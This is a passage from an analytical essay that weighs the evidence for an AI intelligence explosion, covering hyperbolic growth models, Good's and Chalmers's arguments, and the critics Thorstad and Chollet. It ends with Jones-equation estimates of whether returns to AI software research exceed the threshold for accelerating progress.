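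The ecologist Corey Bradshaw (2026) finds that the link between a larger population and faster growth broke down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell consistently as population rose. The poorest regions, where birth rates were highest, made this shift later. According to Kurier, women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

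A shortage of food or space did not end the acceleration. In Bradshaw's data, the reversal came eight years before humanity began using natural resources faster than the Earth could regenerate them. A feedback loop can evidently fail well below any physical limit if one of its links changes, and in this case the growth that the loop produced changed the link.

### Whether the world economy is still accelerating

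Since the 1960s people have become richer as well as more numerous, so total output might have continued to accelerate after population growth stopped accelerating. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, which rose from $1.6 billion a year to about $74 trillion, in 1990 dollars. Unlike von Foerster's curve, the model includes random shocks, so an event such as the Black Death can alter growth for a long time. Starting from 2019, output in the fitted model reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never does so is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that including shocks would make infinite output possible rather than almost certain.

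Roodman's odds allow for random events and for errors in estimating the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that growth follows a different kind of equation. He accepts that infinite output is impossible, and thinks the result points to an unstable system that could collapse as well as explode.

There are also signs that the model has the wrong shape. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data and used it to predict the next figure, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. The simpler curve he draws through the record, which also ends in 2047, has output growing by about 6 per cent a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 per cent a year. Output would have to grow by an average of about 11 per cent a year from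 2019 to reach the $500 trillion that the curve gives for 2037. Population left von Foerster's curve in the same way, with its growth rate falling short before its total did.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) models economic growth as a series of exponential eras. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. In his model, the growth rate is steady within each era and jumps between eras. This fits the recent slowdown in acceleration better than a hyperbola does, since growth should be steady in the middle of an era.

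Hanson's reading still allows for much faster growth. The move to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 280, and the move to industry by a factor of 60. Another jump of similar size would reduce it from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and they don't indicate when a third will come or what will cause it.

Choosing between these readings requires good early data, which do not exist. Most of the studies use the same population estimates, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote in a passage Roodman quotes that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The output figures are even less reliable. Roodman calculated his first one by multiplying a population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400. Hanson uses a series by the economist Brad DeLong (1998), who estimated early incomes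 partly from population growth, using a relationship between the two observed from about 1850 to 1950. For most of history, the output series is therefore derived largely from population estimates and provides little independent support for the hyperbola.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this objection at length in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration over thousands of years. The better data show one large rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which could have been a single transition with its own causes. The economist Charles Jones's model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) combines both explanations. It includes the loop between people and ideas, but the largest contribution to the take-off comes from a change in institutions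 that let inventors keep more of their inventions' value.

A newer analysis, Victor Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also finds a shorter hyperbolic period. It uses population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of roughly 2,000 years, then gradually became faster than exponential, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. By Kremer's figures, population doubled little more than twice between 1700 and 1960. Growth did accelerate, but two doublings cannot show that a hyperbola would remain a good model over the enormous range that a singularity requires.

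### Whether AI could restore the missing link

The loop in Kremer's model broke because higher output stopped leading to more people. Some writers argue that AI could restore the loop by taking the place of additional people. If software can do research as well as a person, anyone with money can add labour by buying more chips and running more copies, just as they can already add machines and factories. In the blog post *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the fall in population growth as having cancelled the singularity, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Ord explains how recent models also substitute AI for people. They measure AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a discovery that doubles efficiency also doubles the research workforce, even without more chips.

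A report by Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Roodman's article, considers whether AI could lead to explosive growth. The report counts AI as transformative if it makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. Like Christiano's standard, this one does not require growth to become infinite.

A loop in which better technology produces more researchers has accelerated growth before, and in Kremer's model it could do so even as each new idea brought a smaller percentage gain, so it is reasonable to take an AI version of the loop seriously.

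The historical data cannot show that the AI version would be strong enough. Each additional person could do every kind of work that people do, from having ideas to building and testing things. An AI system that does only some of this work adds to some kinds of labour and leaves the rest scarce. The rate at which AI research turns effort into better AI is also a separate quantity, which cannot be estimated from past population figures. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from extending the old acceleration. His model has no separate term for AI, so the date is not an estimate of when AI will restore the link.

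In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like if computers were already starting to replace the scarce inputs that limit growth. His answer depends on how easily information technology can substitute for labour and other conventional inputs. If substitution is easy, falling computer prices lead firms to use so much more computing that capital's share of income keeps rising, and growth speeds up. Otherwise, cheaper computing soon adds little, because growth is limited by the inputs it cannot replace.

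Nordhaus looked for several signs of the first case in US data, including accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. Capital's share had risen, but productivity was not accelerating, and most of the tests were negative. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data come from before the language models of the 2020s, so they provide little evidence about what those models can do. National statistics would also be slow to show a loop that began inside a few AI companies, because those companies could become much better at research before their work was a large part of the economy.

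## The argument that machines would design better machines

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not extend any historical curve, so the poor quality of early population and output figures does not weaken it. The argument takes up three sentences of his 1965 paper. In five steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
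2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine therefore designs machines better than any person can.
4. People will have designed the first one, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so an intelligence explosion follows.

### Where "unquestionably" claims too much

The first three steps are sound, given the definition. Good left step 4 unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one better than any that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself.

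This is less secure than it looks, because a machine could be a better designer than a person without ever producing anything that people could not. It might, for example, finish in a week a design that would take a person a year. Good also compares the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people would probably have contributed to its design. A machine slightly better than the best of them might still achieve less than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine could close that gap, but this adds a premise to the argument.

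Step 5 has a larger gap. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good uses "therefore" only for the claim that the machine could design better machines. In the paper he adds that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. But the ability to build a better machine does not determine how much better it will be, how soon it will arrive or how many rounds will follow. Suppose each machine designs a successor 1 per cent better than itself, and each design takes ten years. Everything in the five steps except the last clause would be true, but intelligence would take about 700 years to double.

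In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers repeats a parody of the argument that he heard from a teacher who attended his talk at Berkeley. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Chalmers thinks machine design may differ from teaching in both respects, but showing that it does requires evidence about machine design, which Good's wording does not provide.

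### A mechanism instead of a trend

Kurzweil expects acceleration because he sees it in the historical record. In his 2001 model, the growth rate of computing rises only while spending rises, whereas Good's loop could in principle speed up with no increase in spending. A slowdown in chip improvement would count heavily against Kurzweil's argument but much less against Good's, since better programs also make better machines.

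Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes his argument from Moore's law in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its own code rather than wait for new chip factories. He compares an investment that multiplies its value by 100 in a year with one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour. With constant reinvestment, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

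The mechanism alone doesn't provide a date, so Good had to guess one, whereas Kurzweil could extrapolate a curve to 2045. Past progress is also only indirect evidence of how strong the feedback loop will be, because people did nearly all the designing.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

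1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

He defends the first premise by arguing that people will eventually be able to simulate the brain, because it is a physical system, and that engineers should be able to produce intelligence if blind evolution could. The second premise depends on how people build AI. Some methods are hard to extend, and making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so a machine that reached human level in either of these ways would probably go on to surpass it.

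His timetable is cautious, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition that nothing, such as a war or a shortage of resources, prevents machines or people from using their abilities. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines would choose not to build the next generation.

The third premise is Good's argument again. Chalmers points out that it assumes an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. For example, suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and the best machine they can design has 1.1. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, so by the thesis the best machine it can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than theirs, at 1.21. The next machine has 1.33. The tenth has 2.6, and the 49th is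 the first to pass 100. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as one possible threshold for AI++.

He also describes how the thesis could fail. Perhaps a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Starting from 1, the levels are 1.10, 1.16, 1.18 and 1.20, and they never pass 1.22. Every machine in this chain designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain is only slightly more than two rounds of steady 10 per cent gains would produce.

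Between and beyond these two cases, small differences matter enormously:

| Each gain, relative to the last | First three gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | levels off at 1.21 |
| nine-tenths as large | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | levels off at 2.65 |
| 99 per cent as large | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | passes 100 in round 65, levels off near 17,000 |
| equal | 10%, 10%, 10% | passes 100 in round 49, no limit |
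| a tenth larger | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | passes 100 in round 20, no limit |

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of exponentially shrinking gains must reach a limit. That is correct, but the limit in the third row is far beyond the threshold. As Chalmers says, he needs the thesis to hold only for enough rounds to reach AI++.

The table counts rounds, but a prediction about growth has to be stated in years. If every round takes a year, steady 10 per cent gains produce ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of about seven years. The proportionality thesis by itself therefore supports sustained exponential growth. For growth to accelerate beyond that, the gains must get larger or the rounds must get shorter. Chalmers relies partly on shorter rounds, since he expects machines beyond the human level to run on much faster hardware. Fitting 49 rounds into 30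 years would require rounds averaging about seven months.

### Yudkowsky on cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers offers little evidence for his thesis. He points out that the computing pioneer Alan Turing seems to have been only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Yudkowsky gives a fuller argument. He asks what return an AI would get from "cognitive reinvestment", or using its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, and then using the improved mind to do the same again.

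Yudkowsky explains why the size of the return matters by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number, k, is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces by causing further fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor k reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The doubling took that long because some of the neutrons came from slow decays. If the fast neutrons alone had reached the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks that disagreements about the intelligence explosion are largely disagreements about an equivalent of k, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

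He believes the returns are high for three main reasons.

The first example is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, so large gains in ability did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. Natural selection made steady progress without foresight, and Yudkowsky expects intelligent designers to do much better.

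Farming, science and computers all made further discoveries easier, but people have never been able to use them to make their own neurons faster. An AI, by contrast, could change the system that does the inventing.

Third, human minds seem far from the best possible design. The brains people use to program computers evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting one another, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. There is no obvious reason why improvement should become much harder just above the human level.

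The argument from evolution supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws. If constant effort by natural selection produced constant gains, and a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence A, then A grows exponentially (dA/dt = kA), although the growth could be very fast. Faster-than-exponential growth requires effort to become more productive as intelligence rises. He thinks the evolutionary record may show a moderate effect of this kind, but he admits it is hard to measure. Selection for intelligence may have strengthened over time, and the problems that are hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody observes the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

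### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the growth assumptions. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves quickly to a level many times higher. In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, he called the assumptions behind that claim "scientifically implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", a description his arguments better justify.

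He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines does not help, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

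Thorstad is right that better researchers do not replenish the supply of easy ideas. But they may find ideas faster than ideas become harder to find, and in Good's loop each discovery improves the researcher. Growth in Kremer's population model accelerated in much the same way despite diminishing returns. Rising difficulty alone therefore does not settle whether machine intelligence would grow rapidly. That depends on the relative size of the two effects, which economists have since tried to estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) agree with Thorstad that Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is false if returns diminish enough or if something blocks the loop.

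Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a process that nobody can speed up, speeding up everything else can make it at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that an intelligent system would look for ways around such obstacles, whereas uranium bricks do not push out the rod that is slowing the reaction. This reply is persuasive only where substitutes exist, such as a quicker experiment that answers the same question. Even without substitutes, a tenfold acceleration of AI research would be an enormous change, though not the unlimited loop that Good described.

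Some of Thorstad's best criticism concerns the evidence. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence about returns many rounds later. Many of his contemporaries may have been as intelligent but unable to design a computer, so using him as an example also conflates intelligence with design ability.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar weakness. Bostrom models the growth rate of a system's intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which gives dA/dt = kA², where A is intelligence. He supports this assumption by citing a doubling of capacity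 every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law rose many times over, so the history is evidence that difficulty rose.

Thorstad's argument from performance data is less convincing. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether the gains look linear or exponential depends on the scale, and nobody has established which scale corresponds to the ability to design AI.

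### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks the argument starts from a mistaken picture of intelligence. Crivello quotes the summary of Chollet's 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that there is no general intelligence. He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his example of inborn expectations about the body, such as hands that can grab and eyes that can follow objects. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would gain much less than Good supposed. Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing along with civilisation, but only linearly.

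Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed bodies and culture by writing that, if intelligence needs them, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Language models are a partial example, because they learn from the written record of the culture that Chollet considers essential. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, a reader responds to the claim that no intelligence is general by arguing that a machine would only have to outperform people in this universe, not in every conceivable one.

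Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would likewise have looked magical to people in 1517.

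These two comparisons support different sides. Chimpanzees share a planet with people, and mostly their brains prevent them from building a civilisation. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017. The difference between them came from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, as Chollet would expect. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology.

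Chollet's objection does not show that an explosion is impossible. The loop can continue if AI improves whatever is limiting it, inside or outside the AI. AI researchers work largely with software, so a system that writes better research tools improves its own environment. It cannot produce chips or electricity as easily. The objection is therefore mostly about bottlenecks, and its strength depends on which parts of the environment the AI can improve.

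### Whether there is one quantity to explode

The phrase "10 per cent more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers concedes that if the proportionality thesis holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. For example, if people score 100 and each 10 per cent gain in the first chain above adds one point, the same machines score 101, 102 and 103, and each percentage gain is slightly smaller than the last. He therefore restricts the thesis to scales that roughly match ordinary judgements of intelligence, which leaves considerable room for disagreement.

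He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs an ability, G, such that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. It also needs a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill in programming, and H a particular kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G grows explosively and H does too.

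This version answers the doubt about general intelligence, but it needs a separate premise, that G and H are connected. An AI could become far better at programming without becoming much better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are connected to make an explosion interesting, and he notes that a brilliant designer could build separate systems for whatever it does badly.

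Cunningham and colleagues describe the same issue as a difference between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. AI systems might keep getting better at the tasks that improve AI, or even only at the tests researchers use to measure those tasks, while their usefulness in the rest of the economy grew much more slowly. The feedback loop could then accelerate without transforming the world. It could also begin long before anyone builds the ultraintelligent machine that Good assumed, one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, because the loop requires only enough skill at AI research.

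## Whether research gains outrun rising difficulty

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, but in Good's feedback loop each discovery also increases the amount of research being done. Economists weigh these two effects with the equation behind Charles Jones's 1995 model. When AI systems do the research, the equation implies that progress speeds up above a certain threshold and slows down below it. Several researchers have tried to work out which side of the threshold software is on.

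### Jones's equation

Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β),

where δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. In AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, so when A doubles, reaching a given level of capability takes half as much computing power.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Two researchers may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result, so twice as many people rarely make progress twice as fast. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if λ were 1, but would raise it by only 52 per cent if λ were 0.6.

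The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Past discoveries use up the easy ideas but also supply tools for finding new ones, and β reflects the net effect. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's annual growth rate for A falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles, and if β is 1 it halves.

Suppose people do all the research and their number, L, grows steadily. The percentage growth rate of efficiency, A, is δL^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes two doublings of effort. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls for any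 positive β, however high r is.

### The threshold when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

This has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p > 1, which is equivalent to λ > β and to r > 1. Some papers instead use r for the growth exponent. The two quantities pass 1 together but can otherwise differ, so readers need to know which one a paper means.

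Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the previous doubling took.

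In the equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer. The table shows how far efficiency would rise from a starting value of 1 if the first doubling took six months.

| Time | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
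|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 170 | 64 | 29 |
| 5 years | 65,000 | 1,024 | 139 |
| 7.5 years | no finite value | 33,000 | 650 |

After one year the three cases would be almost impossible to tell apart in real data, so researchers might not know from the first year of fully automated research which side of the threshold they were on. Progress below the threshold can also be rapid. At r = 0.8, efficiency rises 139-fold in five years with no new chips, although its growth keeps slowing down.

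r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly it does so. Forethought's illustrations leave out duplicated effort, which is equivalent to setting λ at 1. With an r of 0.7, each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, whereas at λ = 0.6 it would take 20 per cent longer. Even at λ = 1, efficiency rises about 30-fold within a year if the first doubling takes a month.

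The old loop between people and technology could accelerate with lower returns to research. In Kremer's model, with land at a third of output, the number of potential inventors eventually rose with the cube of A. The growth exponent is therefore 1 + 3λ − β, and growth accelerates whenever r is above one third. Doubling the efficiency of AI only doubles the number of AI researchers, so the AI loop needs returns three times as high to accelerate.

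### Estimates from the economy and from hardware

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that steady progress took ever more research effort in cases ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. For the US economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour, machinery and other inputs does not explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of male college graduates. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom's own method, which assumes that λ is 1, gives a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32.

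*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted a model with random shocks to the same data and got 0.25. But a model in which researchers have no effect on productivity (λ = 0) fits almost as well. The difference is not statistically significant, so the belief that more researchers raised US productivity has to rest on other evidence. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that λ is hard to separate from β, and almost seventy years of data are only about as useful for separating them as three independent observations.

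Computing hardware has had far higher returns. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r was about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high. Ideas became harder to find in chips, as they did elsewhere, but r was still at least fifteen times higher than in the economy as a whole. This high r did not lead to explosive progress in chips, because people did most of the research and better chips did not create more researchers.

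### Estimates from software

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much stronger each new version is. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time the old version would have needed to match the new one. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. From 255 observations they estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate of r is below the threshold of 1, but by only a little more than one standard error. If AI research worked like Stockfish development, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the last.

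In this case, research effort had a statistically significant effect on progress, unlike in the US data. The effect could still be misleading, because developers may run more tests when they already expect the program to improve.

A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but this is exact only once both are growing exponentially at steady rates. In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and well above the threshold. Most estimates for language models still use the shortcut because there is too little data for a better method.

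For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth, which they compared with the number of authors publishing in the field. One observation cannot determine r, so they started from a wide range of possible values, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 38, and used the observation to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90 per cent range |
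|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1. Because r measures progress relative to the growth of research effort, a field can improve slowly and still have a high r. Linear programming improved very slowly, but its median r is about 1 because the number of researchers also grew slowly. SAT solvers are the only field whose whole range lies above 1, but their figure has a weak basis. It relies on a two-year doubling time, inferred by combining Moore's law with a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

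The figures for these fields also measure different things. The equation L = CA requires AI to run on less compute, which allows more copies on the same chips. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes this point and gives the most weight to chess. It considers an r above 1 "very plausible" but does not regard the data as strong evidence that software alone could drive hyperbolic growth. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default return of 1.25 for software. A single default above the threshold suggests more confidence than these ranges justify, though the model allows about a factor of ten of uncertainty in how fast ideas get harder to find.

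### Applying the estimates to AI

Eth and Davidson adjust these figures to estimate r for AI. They start with a central r of 1.4 from computer vision, the field closest to present AI systems, and mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that found a value at least as high for language models. They then consider two upward corrections of up to a factor of two each. The first is for improvements such as fine-tuning and better ways of "thinking" through a problem, which multiply the gains from better training. The second is for entirely new abilities, which are mostly not reflected in efficiency figures. These corrections give a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress was made while the supply of chips for experiments was growing, and in this scenario it stops growing.

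Each of these corrections is a rough guess that could move r across the threshold. The final estimate ranges from half the critical value to twice it, so progress could either speed up or slow down. Forethought still calls a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". That seems defensible as a judgement, but the estimate of r comes more from the corrections than from the data.

The same work also compares progress with effort for algorithms of every kind. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which suggests an r of 4. The same shortcut went wrong for chess, and the measure of effort here is even looser. Nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this estimate of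 r, and it probably deserves very little weight.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and the economist Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways in 2025. They first measured research effort by published papers and got a central estimate above 1. Their second estimate used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues used nearly the same value in 2026. They took efficiency and research effort both to be tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1, and used this to calculate how strong the whole feedback loop is today.

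The estimates closest to the systems in question therefore fall near the threshold. In the equation, an r of exactly 1 gives sustained exponential growth, but these data are too imprecise to support that prediction over acceleration or slowdown. Software returns do look much better than those in the US economy as a whole, but they are not clearly high enough to justify Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur.

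### Why the estimates are weak

Deciding whose research to count is surprisingly hard. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light, but did not know how to add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed to it. AI has the same problem, because many language models use "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves that work out. New fields start small and expand quickly, so a broader count of research would probably grow more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r.

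According to Cunningham and colleagues, no data exist on how much of their research spending the leading AI companies devote to running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding systems' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate based only on staff and chips would miss this growth. If AI systems' work has become a large part of research, research effort is now growing much faster than the threefold rate in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

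The yearly gain in efficiency is just as disputed. OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Epoch AI estimated nine months over a slightly longer period. OpenAI's rougher estimates for other tasks range from six months for translation to 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Forethought shortens this to about six months, partly because the eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training.

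Cunningham and colleagues list several rival figures for language models. Some cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, the shortcut turns them into very different values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
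| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, estimate of 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, estimate of 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, estimate of 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The choice of one input can therefore produce either a clear slowdown or a dramatic explosion. Some of the spread comes from differences in what the figures measure, not from error. The first two rows come from a single study, which found that progress depended on the size of the model, so there may be no single rate of efficiency growth. The later estimates also rely on guesses about how much computing was used in training, because companies have released little information about this since 2024.

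All these returns were measured for human researchers, a limitation that better data would not remove. A thousand copies of the same AI system might duplicate one another's work more than a thousand people with different training would, or they might share every result immediately and waste less effort. λ for AI could therefore differ from the human value, and with r this close to 1, even a small difference would matter.

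Ho and Whitfill add that Jones designed his equation for an economy whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year. The number of AI researchers could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years, far outside the range of data economists have used to test the equation. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time regardless of how many researchers there are.

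Finally, assuming that L = CA means treating better AI as more researchers of the same quality. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would do very little for AI research. If progress produces cleverer researchers as well as more of them, the feedback could be much stronger than r indicates. But if the aim is intelligence rather than efficiency, progress must also be measured in intelligence, which may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, and this would lower r.

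### What experiments could measure

Ho and Whitfill believe that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing statistics and would now learn more from experiments. Staff, chips, data and efficiency have all risen together in the historical record, but an experimenter can vary one input and hold the others fixed.

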